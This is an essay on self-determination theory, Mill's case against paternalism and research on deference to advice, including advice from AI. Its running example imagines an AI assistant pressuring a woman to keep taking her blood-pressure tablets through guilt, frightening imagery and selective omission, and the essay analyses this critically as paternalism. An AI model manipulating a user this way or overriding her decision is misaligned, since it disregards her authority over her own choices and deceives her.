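# Does supporting autonomy also make people better off? Self-determination theory and the dispute over paternalism

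## Autonomy support and the case against paternalism

Self-determination theory is an account of human motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have developed since the 1970s. Its central claim is that people do better and persist longer when they act for reasons they accept as their own than when someone pressures them. Researchers have applied it to schools, workplaces, sport and medicine. It also bears on a dispute in moral philosophy over paternalism, which means interfering with or managing a person's choices for their own good without their consent. Some philosophers judge paternalism by whether it leaves people better off. Others hold that it wrongs people even when it benefits them, because the choice was theirs to make. If people generally fare worse under pressure, then someone who cares only about welfare also has a reason to avoid pressuring them, and the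 two camps might agree about what to do, though for different reasons.

Suppose a 55-year-old woman has taken tablets for high blood pressure for three years, and they make her tired. She tells an AI assistant that she means to stop. She has capacity, meaning that she can understand, retain and weigh the information needed for this decision, and can communicate her choice. She knows that the tablets lower her risk of a stroke. The assistant could press her by describing life after a stroke at length, asking how her children would cope, and refusing to discuss anything else until she promises to carry on. Suppose this would work, at least for a while. The assistant could instead ask what the tiredness keeps her from doing, tell her plainly how stopping changes her risk, and warn her that stopping some of these drugs suddenly can be dangerous in itself. It could add that another drug might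 suit her better and that it thinks she should see her doctor first, then leave the decision to her.

Self-determination theory gives people grounds to doubt whether they should pressure someone for the sake of her health, even when they expect the pressure to succeed and so seem to have good reason to apply it.

### What people need and why they act

Ryan and Deci (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory*, define a psychological need as something people must have to grow and stay well, whether or not they want it. They compare needs to vitamin C, since a person who attaches no value to it will still get scurvy without it. Ryan and Deci recognise three such needs. Competence is the sense of being effective at the things that matter in one's life. Relatedness is the sense of connection to other people, which includes mattering to them and giving to them as well as receiving their care. Autonomy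 is acting willingly, in line with one's own interests and values. They regard these needs as universal, and Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues (2022), in *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True*, repeat that many of the theory's central claims should hold across genders, age groups, countries and cultures.

"Autonomy" here means felt autonomy, the experience of endorsing what one does, rather than independence. A patient who asks a doctor she trusts to choose for her can be fully autonomous in this sense, because she endorses the arrangement. A patient who throws her tablets away to spite a bossy husband may not be, because his bossiness still drives what she does.

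Ryan and Deci focus more on the kind of motivation a person has than on the amount, which is the focus of most theories. They arrange the kinds along a range, and the woman with the tablets could be almost anywhere on it. At the controlled end, she takes them because her husband counts them out and complains if one is left over. A step further along, she takes them even when nobody is watching, because she would feel guilty if she missed a dose. Ryan and Deci call this introjection, meaning that she has taken in somebody else's demand without accepting it. Further still, she takes the tablets because she believes that avoiding a stroke is worth some tiredness, and further again because staying well fits with the rest of what she wants from her life. At the far end, people do something because they enjoy it. People don't take blood-pressure tablets for enjoyment, which is why the middle of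 the range matters so much in medicine.

In self-determination theory, motivation is controlled when people act from outside pressure or guilt, and autonomous when they act because they value or enjoy the activity. Guilt counts as control even though it is internal, so the distinction doesn't depend on whether a motive began inside or outside the person. A doctor's argument comes from outside, but the patient can come to hold it as her own reason, a process Ryan and Deci call internalisation.

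Self-determination theorists doubt that pressure has lasting effects because, on their account, behaviour that depends on outside rewards and penalties tends to last only as long as they do. Guilt can sustain the behaviour when nobody is looking, but it causes tension and inner conflict. A reason that the person has made her own stays with her when the outside pressure is gone. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Using self‐determination theory in research and evaluation in primary care*, give the example of a schoolboy who runs only because his teacher will punish him if he doesn't, and who is unlikely to choose running when he grows up. Similarly, the assistant that pressures someone into a promise at nine in the evening won't be there at breakfast, when she has to keep it.

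### Supporting and controlling, and how researchers tell them apart

Autonomy support is guidance that takes the person's view seriously, gives reasons, offers real options and avoids pressure. Controlling guidance uses pressure, such as orders, threats, guilt or conditional reward. Conditional reward is thought to be controlling because "I'll be pleased with you if you carry on" gives the woman a motive for taking the tablet that has nothing to do with what the tablet is for.

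Supporting autonomy takes more than keeping quiet. Ryan and Deci hold that people internalise a reason most fully when the adviser acknowledges their feelings, explains the rationale and stresses choice. Explaining the rationale requires the adviser to have a view and argue for it. Ryan and Deci also treat structure and informative feedback as supports for competence. An assistant that told the woman only "it's your life" would avoid pressuring her but do little else for her.

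Whether a sentence works as support or as pressure depends partly on the listener. Arvanitis and Kalliris (2017), in *A Self-Determination Theory account of Self-Authorship*, stress that the meaning a person gives to an event is what counts. One patient may hear "Your doctor would want to know" as useful information, and another may hear it as a threat to tell on her, so researchers usually ask the patients.

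Their standard instrument in medicine is the Health Care Climate Questionnaire. *Health-Care, Self-Determination Theory Packet* (Williams, Ryan and Deci, 2022) includes versions for smoking, diet, exercise and alcohol. The original has fifteen statements and the short form six. Patients rate how true each statement is of their practitioners, from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true), and the score is the average. In the smoking version, the first statement is that practitioners "have provided me with choices and options about smoking (including not quitting)". A doctor who offers patches, gum or counselling but treats continuing to smoke as out of the question has not provided the option in brackets. Another statement is that practitioners try to understand how the patient sees her smoking before they suggest changes, so the questionnaire does allow for suggestions.

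Researchers have also used the questionnaire to study whether patients take their prescribed medicines, and the woman could fill it in about the assistant. After the conversation that repeatedly mentioned strokes and children, she might give 1 for options, 2 for understanding her view, 5 for confidence in her ability to make changes, 1 for listening to how she would like to do things, 2 for encouraging questions and 1 for understanding before suggesting. Those scores average 2, while her scores for the other conversation might average 6.

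A score of this kind reflects how the guidance felt to the patient. None of the six statements is about who had the final say. A practitioner who listens well and lays out every option could score close to 7 with a patient whose decision he was prepared to override, as long as he never did so.

A companion instrument, the Treatment Self-Regulation Questionnaire, measures the patient's own motives. Its fifteen statements complete a sentence such as "The reason I would not smoke is" and follow the range described above. For example, the patient may feel pressure from others, feel that she would be guilty or ashamed if she smoked, or personally believe that not smoking is best for her health. Six statements count as autonomous, six count as controlled, and three indicate a lack of motivation. One of those three is that it is easier to do as one is told than to think about it. By this measure,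 people who take a machine's advice because it is convenient are not complying autonomously, even if they comply smoothly.

Researchers can subtract the average controlled score from the average autonomous score. On a seven-point scale the result runs from −6, for someone moved entirely by pressure and guilt, to +6, for someone moved entirely by reasons of her own. De los Santos-Roig, Fusinato-Ponce and Fernández-Alcántara (2023), in *Motivational Influences on Health, Well-Being, and Lifestyle*, use a finer index:

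2 × integration + identification − introjection − 2 × external pressure

Here "identification" means endorsing the value of the behaviour, and "integration" means finding that it fits one's other values. The weights follow the order of the range, so a point for guilt lowers the total by half as much as a point for outside pressure.

The motive questionnaire covers only reasons for doing the healthy thing. No version in the packet covers the smoker who has thought it over and means to go on smoking, and a version for tablets on the same pattern would leave out the woman's reasons for stopping. Studies that rely on the questionnaire can show whether people who take care of themselves do so willingly, but they provide no evidence about people who willingly do otherwise, who are the people the argument about paternalism concerns.

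### The case for paternalism and the charge against it

Each part of the definition of paternalism excludes some cases. Taking the car keys from a drunk driver to protect pedestrians is not paternalism, because the aim is not the driver's own good. A daily reminder that the woman has asked for is not paternalism either, because she consented to it. Telling her frankly that she is making a mistake also doesn't count, because it leaves the choice to her. The word "managing" covers methods gentler than force. An assistant is managing her choice for her own good if it uses her guilt to sway her, or if it keeps quiet about an alternative in the hope that she will give up the idea.

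The welfare case for paternalism is simple, and it is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. People misjudge their own interests in predictable ways. For example, tiredness today is more vivid to them than a stroke in ten years. Arvanitis and Kalliris, who are critical of coercion, grant that without the threat of a fine many people would drive without a seat belt, and that most of them would not defend the habit if they stopped to think. Suppose an adviser can see that a woman is about to make such a mistake and can prevent it with a few minutes of unpleasantness. If what matters is how her life goes, the adviser should step in. Holding back would mean letting her run a serious risk of a stroke for the sake of a principle.

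The reply that draws on Immanuel Kant does not dispute these predictions. Kant held that we must treat persons as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Many of his followers take this to give each person authority over their own life, meaning the moral standing to decide their own matters whether or not they decide well. On this view, the paternalist fails to respect that standing. In the example, the woman has made a decision and the assistant treats it as a symptom to manage. The objection would hold even if the pressure worked and she lived to ninety, because it concerns her standing to decide, not the outcome.

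Arvanitis and Kalliris describe two modern views of this kind. Arthur Ripstein's rests on a right not to have another person usurp one's powers. Joel Feinberg, whom they count as a follower of Mill rather than Kant, compares personal sovereignty with that of a state. Even a small fishing boat infringes a state's sovereignty if it enters territorial waters without permission, whether or not it does any damage. Arvanitis and Kalliris are not satisfied with either view, and point out that a homeless beggar can have a perfect right against interference and almost no room to live. That is a fair objection to anyone who thinks such a right is all a person needs, but it doesn't show that infringing the right is harmless. A Kantian can accept the point about the beggar without abandoning any part of the Kantian view.

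Arvanitis and Kalliris instead base their case against paternalism on self-determination theory. They argue that paternalism is bad because it thwarts psychological needs and undermines self-authorship, which means living by one's own values and choices. They draw the boundary differently from Kantians. They object to rewards, manipulative messages and policies that exploit people's biases while leaving every option formally open, as well as to coercion. But they accept a mild intervention if it affects only the option it targets and encourages something the person endorses or very probably would endorse, especially if the person also learns something that makes the next intervention less likely. Seat-belt laws may well be acceptable on this view. Whether a gentle push to keep the woman on her tablets would be acceptable depends on what she would endorse on reflection, which the assistant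 would have to guess, whereas a Kantian would put her actual decision above anyone's guess.

### The convergence argument

People's dislike of pressure is not enough to support the hope that welfare and respect never really conflict. The full argument has three premises.

1. The welfare premise: autonomy support leaves people better off than controlling guidance wherever the choice between them arises.
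2. The sameness premise: what autonomy support supports is the same thing that respect protects.
3. The sufficiency premise: respecting people because it benefits them is respect enough.

The important word in the welfare premise is "wherever", and proponents of the theory tend to claim less when they write about policy. *Self-determination theory and public policy* (2006) argues that policy promoting autonomous choice is *often* more effective than coercion, especially when judged broadly and over the long term. That would be a good reason for a company to build an assistant that supports autonomy as a general rule. It would not be enough for convergence, because "often" leaves exceptions, and where the assistant could recognise one, concern for welfare would favour pressure again. Researchers in the field have not treated the matter as closed. In *SDT & Health Policy Workshop Post Script*,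 Moller, Rigby and Oliver (2023) describe a conference session at which they asked colleagues whether the theory is philosophically opposed to health mandates at all.

The premise also compares autonomy support only with pressure, but a paternalist can use other methods. An assistant could mention the frightening facts first and the alternative drug last, or not at all, and the woman might feel no pressure. Arvanitis and Kalliris count this kind of manipulation as a threat to autonomy. But if autonomy is a feeling of endorsement, explaining what she loses when she never notices the manipulation requires a further argument.

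That difficulty leads to the sameness premise. The theory concerns felt autonomy, while Kantian respect concerns authority over one's own life. The first seems to be a need, which circumstances can satisfy more or less well, and the second a moral status, which a person has in any circumstances. Arvanitis and Kalliris would bring them together by locating the value of freedom in the experience of autonomy. If that is right, a guide who reliably supports the experience has done all that respect requires. Otherwise, six scores of 7 on the questionnaire would not settle whether the assistant respected the woman.

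If both premises are true, someone who cares only about the woman's welfare will choose autonomy support because it serves her best, and someone who cares only about respect will choose it because it protects what respect is meant to protect. They will send her the same message. This agreement would be enough for many practical purposes, since whoever writes an assistant's instructions could satisfy both people with a single set.

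It would still not fully answer the Kantian charge, which concerns the adviser's reasons as well as its conduct. Suppose the assistant leaves the decision with the woman because it estimates that this works out best for her. Had the estimate come out the other way, it would have brought up the strokes and the children. Her say is therefore conditional on good results, and a Kantian will answer that authority which depends on an adviser's estimate is not authority. The sufficiency premise has to fill this gap.

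This has some merit. The woman wants the assistant to hear her out and let her decision stand, and she gets both whatever the motive. Patients do not usually ask why their doctor is courteous. But people do care about motives when they have to rely on one another. If a friend checked every morning whether keeping his promise was still good for you, he might keep it for years, and you would have reason to feel uneasy the whole time. Like the psychologists, John Stuart Mill needs some version of the premise, because he defended liberty on the grounds that it promotes human happiness.

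The tests of the welfare premise are an experiment with a dull task, efforts to help smokers quit, pooled trials in health care, studies of choice across cultures, compulsory treatment, and trials of AI assistants. Nursing-home experiments and a competent patient's refusal of life support test the sameness premise, and Mill's defence of liberty tests the sufficiency premise. Four requests to an AI assistant test all three premises together.

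## Mill's argument that liberty serves happiness

In chapter 1 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill ruled out paternalism towards adults almost entirely. He argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". The rule covers the pressure of public opinion as well as legal penalties, but it still lets people reason with the woman who wants to stop her tablets, persuade her or even entreat her. Mill was also a utilitarian, meaning that he judged actions and institutions by how much they add to human happiness. A utilitarian would seem to have no reason to rule out paternalism in advance, since interfering with someone may make that person happier.

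In the same chapter Mill declines to rely on any idea of abstract right. Utility is his final standard, but he means "utility in the largest sense", which includes people's lasting interests as beings who can develop. His own life partly explains this broad view of utility. David Brink writes in *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Mill's father trained him from birth as a utilitarian reformer, with Greek at three and political economy at thirteen. After a breakdown in his early twenties, Mill gave feeling, culture and all-round development a larger place in happiness. So when he argues that liberty serves happiness, he is including people's development as well as their pleasure.

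### How liberty is supposed to help

In chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that each person is the best judge of her own interests. She cares more about her own life than almost anyone else does, and she knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances. Officials and neighbours have to rely on general presumptions about people like her, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for her. Mill thinks the public does worse still, because it rarely asks what suits the person and mostly objects to behaviour unlike its own. He concludes that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

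In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that choosing is good for people even when somebody else could choose well for them. He compares the mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. Someone who plans her own life has to observe, foresee, gather information, decide, and keep to the decision, while someone who lets custom decide only has to imitate. Mill grants that the custom may be sound and may even suit her, but he holds that she learns nothing by following it merely because it is the custom. In chapter 5 he applies the same thought to government, arguing that citizens should often sit on juries and run local affairs even where officials would do the job better, because the work trains their judgment.

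In chapter 3, "Of Individuality, as one of the Elements of Well-being", Mill goes further and counts individuality among the main ingredients of happiness. By individuality he means having desires, habits and plans that are one's own. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers. He says that exchanging even the stunted people of his own day for these machines would be a considerable loss, although the machines would do all the work. He accepts that other people might keep someone safely on a good path all his life, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being.

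Other people benefit from liberty too. Mill wants different "experiments of living" because nobody yet knows all the good ways to live, and people learn which ones work by seeing others try them. He admits that few people are original enough to improve on existing practice, but thinks those few can develop only where everyone is free. This argument does little to protect the woman with the tablets, since doctors already know a good deal about what happens when people stop taking them. Mill raises this difficulty in chapter 4, where he imagines a critic who wants to forbid only what long experience has condemned. His reply relies on his other arguments, chiefly that the public has a poor record when it interferes.

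### What psychology could test

Mill claims that choosing leads to wellbeing, because people who choose for themselves get lives that suit them and become better at choosing. He also claims that choosing one's own life is itself part of wellbeing, much as friendship is part of a good life whether or not it improves health.

Psychologists can test whether choosing leads to wellbeing by giving some people a choice, withholding it from others, and comparing the two groups' health, mood or later decisions. They can also test Mill's comparison with muscles, which implies that people who have practised deciding will do better when they meet a new kind of problem.

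An experiment of this sort could not refute the claim that choosing is part of wellbeing. If people under a kind and expert guide were as healthy and cheerful as people who ran their own lives, a defender of the claim would answer that the researchers had not measured part of what makes a life go well. If the researchers then added questions about running one's own life to their wellbeing scale, people who ran their own lives would score higher by definition. Evidence could still make the claim more or less believable. For example, it would be harder to accept if people who had tried both kinds of life had no preference between them.

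Self-determination theory is mainly useful for the testable claim, because it predicts that people who lack autonomy will do worse in measurable ways.

Even if choosing is part of wellbeing, it does not follow that paternalism should be banned. Mill calls individuality *one* of the elements of wellbeing. A paternalist can agree and still argue that it is worth giving up a little individuality for a great deal of another element, such as twenty more years of life.

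### Is each person the best judge?

The best-judge claim has attracted the most criticism, much of it from Mill's fellow utilitarians. James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer and journalist, replied to Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He valued liberty only as a means to the good of society, and thought people had to compare the advantages of liberty and compulsion case by case. His main complaint, which Gerald Dworkin quotes in *Paternalism* (1972), was that Mill had not proved that most adults know their interests so well, and pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never do them good. Henry Sidgwick, another utilitarian, was mostly unflattering in his *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, but he granted that Stephen had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*.

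In the twentieth century the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who sympathised with Mill, also largely gave up the claim that people know their own interests best. As Dworkin quotes him, Hart thought Mill had credited the ordinary person with the psychology of a middle-aged man, whose desires are fairly settled and who knows what will satisfy him. Mill had conceded something similar himself. In *Principles of Political Economy*, which Dworkin cites, he says that people who lack education are poor judges of its value, and that we should trust a person's judgment less when it settles something irrevocably for the distant future and does not rest on experience. The woman with the tablets, for example, has lived with the tiredness for three years but has never had a stroke.

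Sarah Conly, in *Against Autonomy* (2013), built the modern version of this case on psychologists' evidence of systematic error. People give too much weight to what is near, expect misfortune to happen to others, and stay with whatever arrangement they already have. If most people underrate distant dangers, an outsider can make a fair guess about how a stranger has gone wrong, which would be impossible if people erred at random. This makes Mill's complaint about general presumptions much weaker. Conly concludes that governments should sometimes remove an option, such as cigarettes, when the benefits exceed the costs. She argues that this does not replace people's aims with the government's, because smokers want long lives but choose poor means to that end.

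Mill's best reply is that his argument only requires people to judge better than those who would overrule them. Legislators are prone to the same biases, have their own tastes to impose, and do not have to live with the result. This is a good answer to a legislature that would restrict gin because it disapproves of drinking, but it is weaker where an expert knows more. The woman knows her own feelings and circumstances best, but her doctor is the better judge of how far stopping raises her risk of a stroke. A sound decision needs both kinds of knowledge. The doctor can explain the risk in a few sentences, but he can learn how much the tiredness affects her only by asking her and believing her answer. This is a reason to prefer advice to compulsion, and most of the evidence about bias does not undermine it.

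Information does not settle every case. Dworkin describes a driver who knows the accident statistics but insists that fastening a seat belt is so inconvenient that the risk is worth taking. Dworkin thinks this driver is weighing the inconvenience against the risk irrationally and would admit it after a bad crash. Other drivers, including Dworkin by his own account, agree that the belt is worth the trouble but don't fasten it. A seat belt law helps them act on their own judgment, which is what Conly says paternalism does, but it overrules the first driver's judgment about what matters. Dworkin is more hesitant about the law in that case, though he regards wearing a seat belt as a trivial restriction.

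Statistics about bias can't show which kind of driver the woman resembles. Most people may underrate distant risks, but someone who has put up with tiredness for three years to avoid a stroke has plainly not ignored the risk of one.

### From a tendency to a rule

Dworkin sets out the structure of Mill's argument in steps:

1. Restraint is bad in itself, so whoever proposes it has to justify it.
2. The conduct in question affects only the person who engages in it, so nobody can justify restraint by pointing to harm to others.
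3. That leaves the person's own good as the only possible justification.
4. Compulsion either fails to promote that good or does more harm than good in the process.
5. So a person's own good never justifies compulsion.

The fourth step carries the argument, and Mill's reasons for it suggest only that compulsion *usually* does more harm than good.

A utilitarian can still move from "usually" to "never" if nobody can identify the exceptions in advance. To take invented numbers, let 30 out of 100 interferences each do 10 units of good and the other 70 each do 6 units of harm. Interfering every time does 300 units of good and 420 of harm, a net loss of 120, so it is better never to interfere. But an adviser might be able to pick out 40 cases of which 25 really are among the good ones. If he interferes only in those 40, he does 250 units of good and 90 of harm, a net gain of 160. In general, interfering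 pays when

p > h / (h + b)

where p is the chance that it will help, b is the benefit if it does, and h is the harm if it doesn't. Here the threshold is 6/16, or 37.5%. Mill's rule is the best policy only if nobody can pick out a group of cases above the threshold, or if giving someone the power to pick does enough damage of its own.

Mill believed that such a power would do damage. In chapter 1 he says that people who wish to impose their opinions on others are rarely held back by anything except lack of power. In chapter 4 he adds that compulsion undermines gentler methods, because people of independent character rebel against it and may make a show of doing the opposite. His example is the coarse manners that became fashionable under Charles II, after the moral intolerance of the Puritans. Both points strengthen the case for a firm rule, but they are predictions, and they apply more to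 a government than to a single conversation with a doctor.

Dworkin concludes that the utilitarian argument supports only a fairly weak presumption against paternalism. Mill settled for a presumption in the *Principles*, where he discussed government interference in general. Dworkin thinks the rule in *On Liberty* is stricter because Mill has a second argument there, that coercing a person for his own good denies his standing as an independent agent. That argument does not depend on the consequences of coercion. C. L. Ten, in *Mill on Liberty* (1980), also finds important non-utilitarian elements in the essay. For example, Mill refuses to count other people's disgust as a reason for interfering with anyone, although a consistent utilitarian has to count every unpleasant effect, including disgust. If Dworkin and Ten are right, Mill did not arrive at his ban on paternalism from concern for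 happiness alone.

Alan Fuchs, in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism* (2001), disagrees. He reads Mill as a utilitarian throughout and stresses a conceptual link between autonomy and utility. In a related reading, Brink treats Mill's defence of the basic liberties as perfectionist, meaning that people need those liberties to develop and use the capacities that make a human life go well. These readings remove the inconsistency by making self-direction part of happiness. Interfering with someone then does more harm, but the harm is finite, so a large enough benefit could still outweigh it.

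Richard Arneson, in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), defends Mill's rule against its recent critics and objects to the way Dworkin and Joel Feinberg had qualified it. Dworkin would permit restrictions that make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life, and Feinberg would let the state prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is not really voluntary. For Arneson, Mill's rule also protects people who run their lives unreasonably. This view is close to Mill's praise of eccentricity in chapter 3 and to the Kantian idea of authority over one's own life. But the more a defender relies on this view, the less the case for the rule depends on predictions about happiness.

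### The exceptions

Mill's exceptions suggest why he held the rule. In chapter 5, he says that an official may seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. This does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants, and he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is dangerous but the man might cross safely, the official may only warn him, because only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

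The woman's case differs from the man's because she knows about the danger, it is not a certainty, and there is time to talk to her. This is so even if, as a paternalist might say, she does not want a stroke any more than he wants to fall in. Mill treats the sale of poisons in the same way. He would let the law require a label, since no buyer can wish not to know that the contents are poisonous, but not a doctor's certificate in every case, because that would always make the drug expensive to obtain and sometimes impossible. Hart had this chapter in mind when he wrote that Mill took his protests against paternalism to lengths that may now seem fantastic.

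Mill also holds that neither law nor opinion should enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He reasons that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds the result at least bearable. A slave can't leave, so his staying isn't evidence that he finds slavery bearable. By selling himself, he also gives up the liberty that justified letting him choose. Dworkin objects that the evidence about later choices is irrelevant, since the man makes the original choice freely and could be right about his interests. Dworkin thinks the important thing is to keep the man free to make future choices. From this he derives the principle that paternalism is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned.

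That principle is hard to keep narrow, because a severe stroke would leave the woman with far fewer choices than taking a daily tablet does. *Against Paternalism* (1980) goes further and argues that Mill's own views commit him to paternalism once we think of human life as a process of development. Mill has a partial defence, because a state that refuses to enforce a slavery contract isn't forcing the seller to do anything, whereas making the woman take her tablets would require force or threats. In another defence, Fuchs finds at least three senses of autonomy in Mill and argues that they explain the slavery case on utilitarian grounds. A utilitarian can then say that the seller exercises autonomy in a single act but loses the self-directed life that gave such acts most of their value.

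Children are an easier case because they have not yet developed the abilities that the rule assumes. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later recognise the parents were right. But adults share some of children's failings, such as impatience. Mill answers in chapter 4 that society has complete power over people throughout their childhood, and has itself to blame if many of them grow up unable to act on long-term considerations. This is a fair criticism of a country that neglects its schools, but a less convincing answer to Conly, because the biases she describes affect educated people too.

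Mill's last exception, which has aged worst, is for what he calls "backward states of society". He says that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aims at their improvement and achieves it. As Ten explains, the test is whether people in a society are generally capable of improving through free discussion, and Mill's standard is low enough that every nation he was concerned with had met it long ago. Mill spent most of his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India, and in chapter 3 he simply asserts that custom rules "the whole East". The exception fits the contingency objection that a ban on paternalism that rests on its bad results lapses wherever the results are good. Mill dropped the ban where he believed that compulsion worked and discussion did not, and he accepted the rulers' own account of which places those were.

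### What the argument needs from the facts

Mill's argument protects the woman's decision on grounds of happiness alone only if three things are true. First, pressure must tend to fail, or to do more harm than good, even when the adviser is right about the medicine. If frightening her kept her on the tablets for ten years without resentment, chapter 4's prediction that people rebel would be false in her case. Second, advice must achieve most of what pressure would. Mill is confident that well-meaning people have better instruments than "whips and scourges", literal or metaphorical, but he offers no evidence about how often persuasion works. Third, practice in choosing must make people enough better at it to make up for the mistakes they make while practising.

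Self-determination theorists distinguish pressure from persuasion differently than Mill does. Mill objects to compulsion and punishment but allows people to press unwanted advice on one another. Self-determination theorists count guilt as a form of control, so they would object to some of the entreaties Mill allows. If guilt turns out to work badly, a follower of Mill would have a reason to avoid using it, but could conclude little from that about fines or confinement.

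The hardest requirement is that nobody can identify the exceptions in advance. A trial that compares averages can't establish this, because patients whose doctors support their autonomy might do better on average even if a recognisable minority does better under pressure. Mill was writing about a public that knew very little about the people it judged. An AI assistant with three years of the woman's messages may be able to predict her behaviour better than her neighbours or even her doctor can. The better it predicts, the less Mill's point about the ignorance of outsiders applies to it.

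## The dull-task experiment and the giving of reasons

Mill was confident that persuasion could achieve most of what compulsion could, but he never compared them. Self-determination theorists have at least compared different ways of asking. In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) gave university students the task of watching a computer screen and pressing the space bar whenever a dot of light appeared. Like taking blood-pressure tablets, this is something nobody would do for fun.

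### Watching for dots

The experimenters introduced the task in eight ways by combining three variations. They gave some students a reason for doing it, telling them that the exercise could teach them about their own concentration and that air traffic controllers trained on similar tasks. They told some students that many people found it boring and that this was understandable. They used "should" and "must" with some students and invited others to take part. The most supportive introduction offered a reason, some sympathy and an invitation, and the least supportive did little more than tell students what to do.

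Later the experimenter left each student alone for a few minutes, free to carry on with the dots or read magazines, and the researchers recorded how long the student spent on the dots. Psychologists call this a free-choice measure because nobody is asking the student to continue. The students also reported how much choice they had felt, how useful the task seemed and whether they had enjoyed it.

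Deci and colleagues found that the rationale, the sympathy and the softer wording all encouraged students to continue the task on their own. Among students who had received at least two of these supports, those who kept going longest tended to report more choice and see more value in the task. Among students who had received one or none, the pattern reversed, and those who kept going tended to value the task less. Deci and colleagues concluded that the well-supported students had integrated the reason, while the others had introjected it and carried on because they felt they ought to.

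Nobody could have told these groups apart just by timing the students. A company that judged its assistant only by how many people were still taking their tablets after a month would have the same problem.

The experiment is good evidence that the introductions affected persistence, because each student heard a randomly assigned one. It is weaker evidence about what the students felt as they persisted, because they decided how long to go on. A student who had just heard that the task was useful, and had then spent several minutes on it, might call it useful partly to avoid looking foolish. The pressure was also mild, since a stranger who says "must" in a laboratory is much easier to ignore than an assistant that keeps asking how your children would cope. And only boredom counted against the task for the students, whereas the woman has three years of tiredness to weigh against her tablets.

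Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996), in *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning*, explain why someone who cares about welfare should care whether people integrate a reason or introject it. They reviewed laboratory and field studies and report that people who have fully internalised a reason for learning tend to learn better and to be better adjusted. This is an association, and it may partly arise because well-adjusted people find it easier to accept reasons.

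Other researchers have since concentrated on the rationale. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's reading list on the subject, *Rationale*, includes *Choice is good, but relevance is excellent*, a study of schoolwork by Assor, Kaplan and Roth (2002). *The effect of rationale on motivation and performance outcomes* by Steingut, Patall and Trimble (2017), also on the list, is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. It examines performance as well as motivation. It makes sense to separate the two, because an explanation of why algebra matters may make a pupil more willing to do it without making her better at it. Similarly, a good reason for taking a tablet every morning doesn't help a patient who keeps forgetting.

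Much of this research concerns whether people come to see a reason as relevant to themselves. A rationale can seem relevant without being true. The students in the dull-task experiment could not check the claim about air traffic controllers, and the experimenters did not compare true rationales with false ones.

### Empty reasons

A reason can work even if it has almost no content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) had researchers ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a bare request and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed if the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everybody at a photocopier. When the favour was larger, the empty reason did no better than the bare request, with 24% agreeing in each case,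 compared with 42% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush.

Langer and her colleagues thought that people responded to the form of a reason without attending to its content. Valerie Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, partly replicated the study and disputed this explanation. She found that people were less willing to give way to someone who just didn't want to wait than to someone whose reason was outside his control, a distinction they could not have made without listening. The results for the larger favour also suggest that people listen more carefully when they have more to lose. Langer's study therefore gives little support to the idea that an empty reason would keep someone on tablets she wants to stop.

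Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether good reasons make an AI system's advice more persuasive. In one of their everyday moral dilemmas, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Participants marked their answer on a scale from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the altruistic one. They then asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really OpenAI's GPT-4o, and returned to the dilemma with its advice.

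In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, which had 663 participants, the advice was always to choose the selfish option. One group saw sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. Another saw a neutral summary of the dilemma instead of reasons. A third read the absurd claims that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the sale. In the groups that saw sensible reasons or none, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, with no significant difference between the two groups. The absurd reasons had the opposite effect, moving people about 7 points towards keeping the promise.

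Participants did notice the quality of the reasons. Those who saw the sensible ones were more likely to say that AdviceAI had backed up its recommendation and had made them rethink, but they did not change their answers significantly more than people who saw no reasons. In an earlier experiment with 490 participants, the researchers instructed AdviceAI to give some people useless advice. It told one person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. These participants rated its advice far lower than the others did, but when it later gave normal advice about the dilemma, they followed it about as much as the others did.

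Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough and reject it if they see an obvious flaw. That may be right, but the comparison between good reasons and no reasons has a weakness. The neutral summary repeated both prices, $300 and $200, so participants who read it may have supplied the selfish reason themselves rather than simply deferring.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, also found that people accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons. *Justification optional*, which appears to be a later version of the same study, reports 1,269 participants. The result was the same when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser, so the tendency is not limited to AI. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice of any kind gives people an easy way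 out of a dilemma.

These findings may not carry over to the woman with the tablets. Her question is partly medical, and she can't work out for herself that stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous, so a reason can tell her something new. Landes and colleagues also measured people's judgments straight after the advice, whereas self-determination theorists care most about what happens later. A woman who keeps taking her tablets only because the assistant recommended it has little reason of her own to continue when she feels tired again the next week. If deference works this way, reasons could matter a good deal for persistence even though they had no detectable effect on agreement.

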